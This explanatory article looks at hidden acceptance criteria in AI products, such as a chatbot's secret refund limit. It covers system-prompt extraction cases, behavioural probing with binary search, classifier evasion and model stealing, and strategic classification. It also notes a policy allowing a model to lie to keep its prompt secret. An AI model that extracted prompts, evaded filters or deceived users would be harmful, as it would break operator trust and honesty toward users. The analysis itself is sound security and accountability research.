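# Hidden acceptance criteria in AI systems and how users reverse-engineer them

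## What a hidden acceptance criterion is and how it can become known

A hidden acceptance criterion is a condition that affects whether a system accepts, refuses, ranks or passes on a person's request, and that the system's owner does not disclose to that person. It is part of a decision rule, the procedure that turns information about a case into an outcome. Decision rules are often partly public. For example, a lender may announce that it considers income without disclosing how much it requires.

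In products built on language models, the operator, meaning the business that runs the product, has a new place to put such conditions. It can write them in plain English in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's messages to tell the model how to behave. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of what system prompts contain and what users think of them, reports that most providers keep these prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them.

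Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot whose system prompt tells it to approve refunds of up to $200, send larger requests to staff, and not mention the limit. A customer sees only a refund or a message that a colleague will be in touch. Developers do plan products like this. In a forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer describes a support agent for online shops that has a hard cap of about $200 on refunds and hands over to a human after several errors in a row. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI also advises its customers to have agents pass decisions such as large refunds to a person.

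### How the rule reaches the model

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has separate labels for OpenAI ("system"), the business that built the application ("developer"), the user, the model's earlier replies, and tools, which are programs the model can call. The shop's refund rule is a developer message under these labels. People commonly call both system and developer messages "system prompts."

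Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with openly available models, explains that a template then joins the list of messages into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually adding markers to show who is speaking. The model only continues that sequence. In the guide's example, the system message tells a small model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Both messages go in as a single string, and the reply begins "Matey". Someone who saw only that reply could make a fair guess at the instruction.

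The application adds tool results to the same string. To look up the price of a kettle, the refund chatbot writes a request to the shop's order system, the application appends the result as a new message, and the model continues from there. By the time it replies to the customer, the string contains the $200 limit, the complaint and the order record.

That format does not make the limit binding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stresses in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. The system prompt takes precedence because developers train models to prioritize it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the result as a governing layer that the model is trained to obey even when a later user message conflicts with it. Because of this training,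 the model will usually apply the refund rule and decline to recite it, but neither is guaranteed.

### Criteria outside the prompt

The shop could instead have put its limit in ordinary code, which is the simplest alternative. The function that pays out money would then reject any amount above $200, whatever the model writes. Security specialists prefer this approach. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software vulnerabilities, tells developers not to delegate critical controls to a model, because these controls must be deterministic and auditable.

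Criteria can also sit in filters, which are separate programs or smaller models that inspect a message before the main model receives it, or a reply before the customer does. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a digest of the company's advice, lists classifiers for off-topic and unsafe requests, blocklists, limits on message length, and a risk rating for each tool, which can trigger a pause before a large refund. Operators can also apply criteria when routing requests, sending some to a specialised or cheaper model. The customer notices, at most, that the answers have got worse. When a model marks essays or ranks job applications, the criteria may be in a grader's rubric, the list of features that earn points.

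A criterion is least visible when the model learned it in training, because it can then affect what the model does without appearing anywhere in the conversation. *Claude's constitution* (2026), for example, is a long statement of the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic says the document is part of the training process and directly shapes Claude's behavior.

A customer who obtained the shop's entire system prompt might therefore still not know its decision rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes the same caveat about the company's published rules, which describe the model but not monitoring, policy enforcement or other layers of the product. Conversely, a customer who finds that claims of $210 always go to staff has learned something about the limit, but not whether a prompt, a filter or a line of code enforces it.

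### Secret strings and secret rules

System prompts can hold two very different kinds of secret. In OWASP's examples, one prompt contains the credentials for a tool, and another, for a bank's chatbot, contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day.

The credentials are a secret password. The chatbot's ordinary conversations would be the same if the password were different, so a customer can talk to it for a year and learn nothing about the password. It stays secret unless someone discloses or guesses it.

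The limit is a secret rule, and its outcomes depend on its content. Write L for the refund chatbot's limit. If the chatbot approves every request up to L and sends on everything above it, then any approved amount a and any amount b that went to staff satisfy

a ≤ L < b.

If a chatbot refunds one customer $120 but tells another, who asks for $260, that a colleague will call, its refund limit lies between those amounts. A third request for $190 would narrow the range. For simple rules, learning theory can give the exact number of requests needed to identify a rule. Refusing every question about its instructions would not prevent this, because the chatbot must still decide each request. OWASP therefore expects attackers to work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching the results, even if the exact wording is never disclosed.

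A rule affects outcomes only in cases that meet its condition, so users can't detect it without such cases. If no customer of a sock shop ever claims more than $40, nobody will discover the $200 threshold. Almost nobody will notice a clause that applies only to accounts with five earlier refunds, and if a clause approves any claim containing a certain nonsense phrase, that phrase is in effect a password. An inference can also become outdated when the rules change. Neumann and colleagues record that xAI added and removed several instructions for its chatbot Grok within one week in July 2025.

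Exam questions fall somewhere in between. A question is a string, but the examiner has to show it to people to use it, and anyone who sees it may remember it and pass it on. Test designers track this risk through item exposure, the share of test-takers who are shown a given question.

A hidden criterion also differs from a password in what an outsider gains by learning it. A stolen password works at once. OWASP suggests that knowing the bank's limit would let attackers exceed it, but that follows only if the model alone enforces the limit. If code enforces it, the knowledge is less useful, but a customer can still split a doubtful $380 claim into two $190 claims, which no code check on single transactions will stop.

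### How a rule gets out

The most direct way to learn a hidden criterion is extraction, which means getting the model to state its hidden instructions, word for word or in paraphrase. Success rates vary a great deal with the model and the method, but sometimes a plain request is enough. In *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking ChatGPT in July 2025 for an exact copy of the instructions behind its new study mode. A model can make up a plausible prompt, but several approaches produced the same text, which persuaded Willison that it was real. Extraction can also reveal rules that a model learned in training. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that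 the company had used the document in training, and in January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution, which is more than ten times as long as that model's published system prompt.

Refusals can also reveal hidden instructions. OpenAI describes a case where a hidden instruction bans the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions contain that word. OpenAI wants the model to decline to answer. This protects the secret only if the model would also decline when the word is absent; otherwise, refusing amounts to a yes. OpenAI concedes that some cleverly built questions make any refusal revealing, and that lying may then be the model's only way to keep the secret. OpenAI allows this as a last resort.

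Behavioural inference means working out a hidden rule from ordinary outcomes, without any statement from the system, as the refund customers did. People often do this by probing, which means sending chosen inputs to learn the rule from the outputs. In August 2025 Willison sent "current date" to OpenAI's GPT-5 through the developer interface, and the model returned the right day. Training cannot give a model the current date, so some hidden text had to be supplying it. When Willison added an instruction to speak French, the model gave the date in French, which showed that the developer's own prompt had not displaced the hidden one. The outsider here was a paying developer, in the same position towards OpenAI as the shop's customers are towards the shop.

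Users can also pool what they find, which matters most when each person gets only one decision. Someone with one broken kettle learns only which side of the threshold their case falls on, while a hundred disappointed customers on a forum can estimate the threshold quite closely. Pooling also helps users check extracted prompts. When another user obtained what looked like GPT-5's hidden prompt, Willison could not reproduce it, but he searched a code-sharing site for one of its odder phrases ("desired oververbosity") and found a similar prompt that had leaked from ChatGPT earlier.

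Finally, people can learn a rule from files, staff or page code without getting it from the model. If the shop's refund form disables its button above $200, anyone can read the limit in the page's source. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the user's own computer, and Willison intercepted its system prompt there. A company may also reveal a rule when it explains a failure. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed prompt lines that were missing from the prompts it had already published.

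### Two distinctions that are harder than they look

Deliberate opacity is choosing to withhold a rule. Technical inscrutability means that a rule is hard to understand even for people with full access to it, as when the behaviour is spread across billions of trained numbers. The $200 limit is a clear example of deliberate opacity because it could be disclosed in one short sentence.

Now suppose the shop adds a line to its prompt telling the model to send any suspicious claim to staff. The shop chooses to hide that line, but publishing it would tell customers very little, because what counts as suspicious depends on how the model has learned to read the word. The shop doesn't know this either and, like its customers, could find out only by trying cases. Grok 4 showed a similar problem when it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. According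 to the explanation from xAI that Willison quotes, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and went looking for those of the company or its owner. If that is right, there was no written rule to withhold, but people who asked such questions were still subject to a condition that nobody had told them about. Publishing the prompt reveals criteria that a company has written down and withheld, but testing is needed to find those that the company itself doesn't know.

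The other distinction is between gaming a criterion and honestly improving once it is known. Decision-makers rarely observe the quality they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for it, such as card use for willingness to repay or a photograph as evidence that a kettle is broken. Gaming means changing the proxy to get a better outcome without changing the quality, while honest improvement changes the quality itself. For example, a borrower who learns that missed payments count and stops missing them has become a better risk.

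But suppose a customer whose kettle really is broken sends a photograph only after reading on a forum that the chatbot favours claims with pictures. By the definition this is gaming, because the kettle is no more broken than before, yet it turns a wrong refusal into a right approval. The damage comes from customers who photograph somebody else's kettle. Keeping the rule secret to stop them also stops customers with broken kettles from sending the photograph they need, so the shop wrongly refuses their claims. Theorists use the term "price of opacity" for the extra prediction error a decision-maker suffers because applicants respond to a guess at the rule instead of the rule itself.

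### Two questions about secrecy

Neumann and colleagues list reasons for keeping prompts confidential, including protecting proprietary methods and stopping users from getting round safety mechanisms. These reasons all depend on the prompts staying secret, at least for long enough to matter.

If hiding a criterion does prevent gaming, the main loss may be accountability, meaning the ability of affected people, auditors, courts or regulators to find out what rule an owner applied, challenge it and have it corrected. OpenAI itself argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question it. Whether the danger of gaming can outweigh that need is as much a legal and political question as a technical one.

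People can also differ in how much they know about a criterion. A reseller who files forty claims a month will know the shop's limit to within a few dollars, while a customer with one broken kettle will not know there is a limit.

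## How many decisions reveal a rule: results from learning theory

Learning theory studies how many examples it takes to identify an unknown rule. Its simplest result applies to the refund chatbot. Suppose a customer knows that the chatbot pays claims up to some limit, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,000, and can file as many claims as they like. The fastest method is binary search, in which each claim splits the remaining possible limits in half. If the limit is $200, the chatbot sends claims for $500 and $250 to staff, pays $125 and $187, sends $218 and $202 to staff, and pays $194, $198 and $200. It sends the tenth claim, for $201, to staff, so the customer now knows that the limit is $200.

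No method can guarantee finding the limit in fewer than 10 requests. Each answer is a yes or a no, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k rules. There are 1,001 possible limits, and nine answers can distinguish at most 512, while ten can distinguish up to 1,024. A limit set to the cent has about 100,000 possible values, but 17 requests are enough to find it.

Ten requests suffice only if the customer can choose the amounts. If 100 customers file genuine claims for amounts spread at random between $0 and $1,000, the gap between the largest paid claim and the smallest one sent to staff will average about $20. Narrowing it to a dollar would take around 2,000 such claims. These figures hold only if nothing except the amount matters, the chatbot applies the limit every time, and the shop never changes it.

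### Rules with several conditions

Many written policies are lists of conditions that must all hold, such as a photograph from the customer and an account over a month old. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) is the standard analysis of how outsiders recover such rules. Someone with one approved claim can recover the list exactly by changing one yes/no feature at a time and noting which changes lead to a refusal. This takes n requests, where n is the number of features that might matter. With 20 features, about a million lists would fit the first approved claim, and 20 requests are enough to find the right one.

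Other systems add up points. A linear rule gives each feature x a weight w and refuses a case when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T,

where T is a threshold. Lowd and Meek's attacker knows which features the rule uses, can submit any combination of them, and sees only yes or no. The attacker also starts with one accepted and one refused example.

The attack begins by changing the refused example into the accepted one, one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the decision must carry weight. Suppose it is the amount claimed. A binary search on the amount then finds a claim almost exactly on the boundary. The attacker lowers the amount by a known sum, say $50, and varies another feature until the decision flips again. If making the account 100 days newer flips it, each day of account age counts for as much as 50 cents. Repeating this for every feature gives all the weights relative to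 one another, which is enough, because doubling every weight and the threshold would leave the decisions unchanged.

For features that can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek prove that this method finds each weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, for any ε the attacker chooses. The number of requests grows only polynomially with the number of features and the written length of the rule. They assume a known lower bound on the ratio between any two non-zero weights.

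Yes/no features are harder, because there may be no case close enough to the boundary for a small weight to change the decision. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. But an attacker may not need to learn the rule to get a case accepted. If every change to a case counts equally, their algorithm finds an accepted case with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again in polynomially many requests.

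They tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A simulated spammer changed words in a message and checked whether it got through. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack took about 25,000 test messages against one filter and 10,000 against the other. Across all the word lists they tried, more than half the attacks got a message through with at most 17% more word changes than the minimum needed. However, in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not begin because no change to the words in the message body altered the decision.

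### Systems that return a score

A system that reports a score with its decision gives away much more. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied commercial services that let customers query a model and returned a probability for each answer. A common type of model, logistic regression, computes that probability from a weighted sum of d features:

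p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Inverting this formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each returned probability provides a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant β. Solving for them takes exactly d + 1 queries if the equations are linearly independent and the service reports its scores precisely.

In the experiments, copying a model this way took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. With the scores hidden, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on the same models, 50 times as many. A different method, which repeatedly retrains a copy, matched over 99% of decisions after 827 queries. Hiding the scores slowed the attack but did not stop it, and rounding them did less. For a related type of model, rounding scores to four or five decimal places gave no protection, and rounding to two still left the attacker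 far better off than yes/no answers would.

Tramèr and colleagues also ran the attack on live services, against models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they needed 1,485 queries, costing 15 cents, to copy a model that predicts income from census data. A hiring tool that showed applicants a precise match percentage would be vulnerable to the same attack if applicants could resubmit freely.

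### Rare triggers

Lowd and Meek give their attacker a refused example to start from. When a condition rarely applies, finding that example takes most of the effort. If a condition affects one input in 1,000, the chance of triggering it at least once in n random probes is 1 − 0.999^n, which reaches 95% at n = 2,995. After 1,000 probes, there is still a 37% chance of never having triggered it. For a condition that affects one input in a million, reaching 95% takes about three million probes.

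A single hit makes the search much easier, because the prober can then vary one feature at a time, as before. A good guess also helps. A customer who suspects that the shop counts earlier refunds can test accounts with one, two and three of them instead of probing at random.

In the extreme case, such as a nonsense phrase that works as a password, there is no shortcut to finding the rule. Lowd and Meek describe a rule that accepts exactly two combinations of n yes/no features. An attacker who knows one can find the other only by trying combinations until one works, and 40 features allow about a trillion.

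A rule that rarely applies is hard to discover, but less so for the people it targets. A reseller who depends on refunds will soon run into a clause about five earlier refunds, while an outside auditor who samples ordinary cases will probably miss it.

### Unreliable answers

Suppose the shop makes probing harder by randomly reversing 20% of its decisions, with a fresh draw for each request. The customer can ask each question several times and go with the majority answer. If they ask seven times, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time, but binary search uses ten questions, and one wrong answer gives the wrong limit. Asking each question 15 times takes 150 requests and finds the right limit about 96% of the time.

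The customer can find the limit with fewer questions by assigning a probability to each possible limit and always asking about the median, instead of repeating every question equally. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes how to update the probabilities after each answer. If 20% of answers are wrong, the customer multiplies the probabilities of the limits consistent with the answer by 1.6 and the rest by 0.4.

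Information theory gives the minimum number of requests needed to find a hidden limit. If each answer is wrong with probability p, it carries on average at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), about log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) requests are both necessary and sufficient to search n values as n becomes large. For p = 0.2, an answer carries at most 0.278 bits on average, so searching 1,000 possible limits takes about 36 requests. A bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) also accounts for how confident the user needs to be in the result, and gives about 41 requests if a 5% chance of error is allowed. These formulas are exact only as n grows without bound, so the figures for 1,000 values are approximate.

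If the shop wrongly decides one claim in five, the customer therefore needs only about four times as many requests to find the rule. Reversing 45% of decisions would raise the number to nearly 1,400, but the decisions would then barely depend on the shop's refund policy.

Repeating the question helps a customer only if the shop makes a fresh draw each time. If it draws once for each customer and sticks to the answer, the customer would have to vary the claim or find other people to ask.

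### One attempt a year

For a visa, a scholarship or a university place, each person may get one decision a year. A single applicant using binary search would then need ten years to find a threshold among 1,001 possible values. A group can find it faster, but if all the decisions arrive on the same day, nobody can use one applicant's result to choose what another submits that year. In each round, m applicants can divide the remaining range into m + 1 pieces and learn which piece contains the threshold. The group therefore needs 1,000 applicants to find the threshold in one year, 31 a year to find it in two years, or 10 a year to find it in three.

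Even these figures overstate how easily the group can infer the rule, because they assume that its members are alike except for the one feature they vary. Real applicants differ in dozens of ways, and few would give up a year's application to test a chosen case, so they mostly have to work with whatever cases come up.

A group can also exploit a rule without learning it. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, examined a system that flagged US airline passengers for closer searches using a secret profile. They argued that a terrorist group could send members on harmless trial flights, then choose someone who was never flagged to carry out the attack.

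Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that this assumes that the group has an unlimited supply of members, that they are flagged independently of one another, and that their ratings never change. They also showed that probing can lower an attacker's chance of success. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of being on the flagged list and will go ahead only if the chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial flight, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time. With a trial flight, the attacker gives up whenever the trial leads to a closer search, and the overall success rate falls to 32%.

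### Changing the rule and limiting requests

Owners can also try to change a rule faster than people can work it out. If the shop draws a completely new limit every week, customers need another ten requests each time to find it. But a limit exists for a business reason, so it usually can't change much. If it shifts by at most $20 in either direction, there are 41 possibilities, and customers can find the new value in six requests. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against a filter that its owner frequently retrains.

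A cap on requests still lets a customer find an approximate answer. Three well-chosen claims narrow a range of $1,000 to about $125, which may be enough for a cheat. A cap on each account also doesn't stop people from opening several accounts or sharing what they learn. Charging for requests works only if the price is high compared with the gain, and Amazon's fee of a hundredth of a cent per prediction was far too low.

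### Kerckhoffs's principle and Pavlovic's objection

Cryptographers faced a similar question. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing about military ciphers, argued that a system must remain secure even if the enemy captures it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this as "the enemy knows the system." In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key becomes public. A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked design.

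Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, questions Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. He compares the system to a lock and the secret to its key, and notes that people often rely on locks that work only through obscurity. A child-proof catch has no key and works only because a toddler doesn't understand it. DVDs carried their own decryption keys, hidden where most owners would not look.

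Pavlovic mainly objects to modern cryptography's assumption that an attacker has limited computing power but will think of any attack that exists. He sees no good reason to treat ingenuity as unlimited when computing power is not. He proposes measuring how hard an attack is to devise, separately from how hard it is to run, and building systems for which attacks are hard to devise.

Pavlovic's defence of obscurity is much narrower than it sounds. He accepts that reverse engineering is generally easy, and his proposal assumes that attackers can read the system's code. He also explains that a program is harder to hide than encrypted data because it must still run while disguised. A refund limit has the same problem, since the shop must keep applying it. Finding the limit also takes no ingenuity, because most people would think of something like binary search on their own.

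Pavlovic also argues, more usefully for the shop, that defenders should study attackers as closely as attackers study them. Claims for $500, $250, $125 and $187 from one account make an easily recognisable pattern, so the shop could send that account's next claim to a person. Somebody who spreads the claims over ten accounts would be harder to spot.

### Random audits as the key

If the rule is bound to become known, the shop needs another secret to serve as a key. Using the system must not reveal this secret, and the shop must be able to replace it easily. Using the system does reveal a threshold. A random draw meets both requirements, because earlier draws don't help predict the next one and the shop makes a new draw for each claim.

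Suppose the shop publishes its limit and announces that staff will check 8% of smaller claims, chosen at random. A customer who knows this still can't tell whether staff will check the next claim. Chakrabarti and Strauss make the same point about airports. Suppose an airport can search 8% of passengers closely. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, a person who has learned that the profile misses them faces a 2% chance of being searched. Picking all 8% at random gives everyone an 8% chance, whatever they know.

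Since 2007, the Los Angeles airport police have used software to randomise their road checkpoints and dog patrols, because adversaries can observe and exploit regular patterns. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the software, which sets the odds using a model in which the attacker sees the defender's policy before acting. The odds therefore already allow for the policy becoming known, and only the day's draw has to stay secret.

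Random audits have an advantage over random answers because an audited claim should still get the right result, only later, whereas reversing a decision at random makes it wrong.

An audit deters people only if they mind being caught. In *Fighting Terror with Uncertainty*, Blaze observes that random checks work for taxes and train fares because the penalties influence even people who aren't checked, and argues that they fail against suicide bombers. The shop has a milder version of this problem. If it audits 8% of claims, a false claim for $190 is worth 0.92 × $190, or about $175, on average. To offset that, the penalty for being caught would have to be nearly $2,200. If the shop's harshest penalty is closing an account worth $500 to the customer, it has to audit about 28% of claims.

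The audit must also be able to detect cheating. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, selecting passengers for a second search achieves nothing if that search is no better than the first. They conclude that improving the basic check for everyone may help more than better profiling. Similarly, if staff can't tell whether a photograph shows the customer's own broken kettle or someone else's, their audits won't deter cheating, however they choose which claims to check.

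### Rules that a language model follows inconsistently

These results treat the system as a fixed rule, sometimes with random errors added. But a chatbot whose payment limit is set in a prompt might pay $150 every time, $195 usually and $210 occasionally. Users could then look only for the amount at which the chance of payment falls below 50%, because there would be no exact limit.

Gretta and Price analyse this kind of search, which toxicologists also use to find the dose that kills half a population. Errors become more common close to the answer, so the search takes longer. The main term of their formula gives about 340 requests to find, among 1,000 possible amounts, one at which the chance of payment is within ten percentage points of 50%.

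Their guarantee holds only if the chance of payment falls steadily as the amount rises, which may not be true with a language model. A polite request for $205 could succeed where a blunt one for $180 fails. Tone would then be a feature, as would anything else in the message that affects the model. Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker already knows the features, but nobody, including the shop, has a complete list of them for free text.

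The theory can also overestimate how many decisions a user needs to see, because it counts yes/no answers or scores, while a chatbot replies in sentences that can include reasons. If a chatbot tells a customer that it refused a claim because the amount was too high, the customer knows which feature to vary and can start the binary search with the next claim.

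## Does hiding the rule pay? Models of strategic applicants

People who deal with a hidden rule usually learn roughly what it is. A customer who has filed three claims may know the refund limit to within $125, and a borrower may have read on a forum that a second credit card helps. If they act on such guesses, they are still gaming the rule, but its owner can no longer predict how. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, offers ways to work out whether the owner gains or loses from secrecy.

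### Strategic classification

A classifier is a decision rule that puts each case into a class, such as accept or refuse. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model of people who change their features to get past one. In its example, a school favours children from homes with many books because they tend to do well. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

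The model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker first commits to a classifier f, which gives any set of features x the value 1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). Each applicant then changes x into some u at a cost c(x, u), and chooses the best response

Δ_f(x) = argmax_u [ f(u) − c(x, u) ],

meaning the u that makes the bracket as large as possible. Going from refusal to acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. Applicants who would otherwise fail therefore make the cheapest change that gets them accepted, provided it costs less than 2. Everyone else stays put.

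The decision-maker's error is the share of applicants for whom f(Δ_f(x)), the decision after any changes to their features, differs from h(x), the correct decision given their original features. Changing features never makes anyone better qualified in this model, so it is pure gaming.

A decision-maker who knows applicants' costs can compensate by raising the threshold. If no family would buy more than 100 books to win a place, a school that wants children from homes with 200 can demand 300. Families that started with 200 or more will buy enough to reach 300, and the others won't find it worthwhile. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, as they do with books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard.

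Everyone in this model knows the rule. Hardt and colleagues justify this by arguing that secrecy is "not a robust solution", since a rule may leak and outsiders can often learn it from its outcomes. They accept that some problems may require secrecy.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when a firm prepares for gaming in this way and then hides its rule. Each applicant sees m past cases with their decisions, uses them to form an estimate f̂ of the rule, and responds to the estimate. The firm still decides by f, so its error is

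err(f, f̂) = P[ h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x)) ].

The price of opacity is err(f, f̂) − err(f, f), the firm's error when it hides its rule minus its error when it publishes the rule. If the difference is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

Suppose applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and applicants who score 0 or above are qualified. Anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points, so the robust threshold is 2. If the firm publishes this threshold, all the qualified applicants and no others can reach it, so the firm makes no mistakes.

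Now suppose the firm hides the threshold and applicants believe it is 1.8. Those who start between −0.2 and 1.8 raise their scores to 1.8. Those between 1.8 and 2 think they have already passed, so they do nothing. Both groups fail, so the firm refuses every qualified person who started below 2. These people make up about 48% of the population and 95% of qualified people.

If applicants believe instead that the threshold is 2.2, everyone who starts above 0.2 reaches at least 2.2 and passes. The only qualified people who fail are those who start between 0 and 0.2, about 8% of the population, because they think they can't reach the threshold and don't try.

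A low guess does more damage than a high one because everyone who relies on it stops short of the real threshold. How far short hardly matters, so even a guess of 1.99 would lead to the same 48% of wrong refusals. A high guess puts off only the people who could barely reach the real threshold, and it does less harm the closer it is to that threshold. If applicants believed the threshold was 2.01, the firm would wrongly refuse only 0.4% of the population, although many others would go slightly further than they needed to.

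By ordinary standards, 1.8 is a good estimate. It disagrees with the real rule only about scores between 1.8 and 2, where just 1.3% of people start. But applicants who respond to the estimate move to 1.8, at the edge of that range. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result changes because they respond to an estimate:

E = { x : f(Δ_f(x)) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x)) }.

When applicants believe the threshold is 1.8, E contains everyone from 0 to 2.

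Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in E would pass under the published rule but fails under the hidden one. In their model, people who know the rule pass whenever it is worth the effort, so making them guess can add refusals but not acceptances. An added refusal makes the decisions less accurate if the person is qualified and more accurate if they aren't.

Write E⁺ for the qualified people in E and E⁻ for the unqualified ones. The price of opacity is then

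P(E⁺) − P(E⁻) = P(E) − 2P(E⁻).

The published rule would wrongly accept everyone in E⁻, so P(E⁻) can't be larger than err(f, f). The price must therefore be positive if

P(E) > 2 err(f, f).

This is Theorem 2 of the paper, which splits err(f, f) into the error of the best possible rule and the extra error from learning a rule on limited data. If the published rule makes few mistakes, secrecy can correct only a few, so most of the refusals it adds must be wrong. For example, a firm whose published rule gets 3% of cases wrong is sure to lose accuracy if secrecy changes the result for more than 6% of applicants. Below 6%, secrecy could raise or lower accuracy.

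### Simulated applicants and real loans

Ghalme and colleagues simulated the example above, giving each applicant between 4 and 4,096 past cases to learn from. With very few cases, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points, roughly the maximum possible when half the population is qualified. It fell to about 30 points at around 100 cases and then levelled off, even though the applicants' estimates already had very little error at around 30 cases. The price may have stayed high because, as in the worked example, nearly all applicants fail if they rely on an estimate that is even slightly too low.

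The next experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with six features that borrowers could change, such as card use and available credit. A simple classifier got 84% of the requests right when no one changed their features. The method from Hardt and colleagues did about as well when simulated applicants knew the rule and gamed it. When applicants had to estimate the rule from past cases, accuracy was about 9 points lower with few cases and still about 4 points lower with 4,096, far more than most borrowers will ever see. With 1,024 cases, most applicants who changed their features did so in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough.

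These numbers don't measure what secrecy costs an actual lender. Ghalme and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched Prosper's own credit grade, whether or not the borrower repaid, and the data included only loans that had been funded. The applicants' responses came from the best-response formula, so testing whether real borrowers behave this way requires field evidence.

One objection is that sensible applicants would allow for error by aiming a little higher than their estimate. Ghalme and colleagues tested this by letting applicants put in extra effort equal to 1% or 10% of the most they would ever make. This reduced the extra error caused by hiding the rule when applicants had seen many cases, but eliminating it took both the 10% margin and about 1,000 cases.

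Secrecy most hurt creditworthy applicants who had little information. When a firm raises its bar to counter gaming, many qualified applicants must also change their features to pass, and they need to know the rule to make the right changes. Among creditworthy applicants who would have passed under a published rule, roughly half failed under a secret one if they had seen few past cases. Overall accuracy fell by less because secrecy also kept out some applicants with poor grades.

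Prosper once had a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could also simulate users who learned only from friends and friends of friends. One user would have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all of their contacts had been refused, so they changed features that were already good enough and lost the loan. Another could have qualified with reasonable effort but had too few contacts to realise it. A third, who was well connected, correctly expected to pass and changed nothing.

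### When secrecy improves accuracy

All these results concern a firm that has raised its threshold because it expects gaming. Suppose instead that a firm in the worked example leaves its threshold at 0, where qualification begins. The table compares the two firms' error rates, as percentages of the population.

| What applicants do | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Know the threshold | 0% | 48% |
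| Guess 0.2 too low | 48% | 0% |
| Guess 0.2 too high | 8% | 46% |
| Don't change anything | 48% | 0% |

Secrecy works perfectly for the unprepared firm if applicants do nothing or aim too low, and the price of opacity is −48 points. Almost all of this benefit disappears if applicants aim slightly too high, because unqualified people then also pass. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in a simulation with two overlapping groups of applicants, and it stayed negative no matter how many cases the applicants saw.

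An unprepared firm with a secret rule can therefore be as accurate as a prepared firm with a published one. If applicants don't respond to the secret rule at all, they also spend less than they would under the published one. With a published threshold of 2, qualified people spend an average of 1.2 each on raising their scores, more than half of what they gain by passing.

A firm that could predict its applicants' guesses could choose the better column of the table. Ghalme and colleagues prove that such a firm can learn a rule suited to those guesses from a limited number of examples, much as it could if the rule were public. But a firm that hides its rule usually doesn't know what applicants believe the rule is, and those beliefs can change. People who aim too low and fail have good reason to aim higher next time, and that change harms an unprepared firm most.

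### When applicants can really improve

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models applicants who can do more than game the rule. An employer offers a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented people. It can observe a causal feature, such as training, that affects how well someone does the job, and a correlational feature that is only associated with talent. The model's assumptions favor secrecy, because applicants can't guess the correlational feature unless the employer reveals it. Once they know about it, they can easily copy it, so it no longer helps the employer identify talent.

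The employer may still gain by revealing its rule. Suppose the job is worth 10 to an applicant, and a training course costs talented people 6 and everyone else 12. If the rule stays hidden and the feature reliably identifies talent, nobody needs the course. If the employer publishes the rule, everyone copies the feature, so talented people take the course to stand out. The others don't, because the course costs more than the job is worth. The employer can still tell the two groups apart, and its new staff are better trained.

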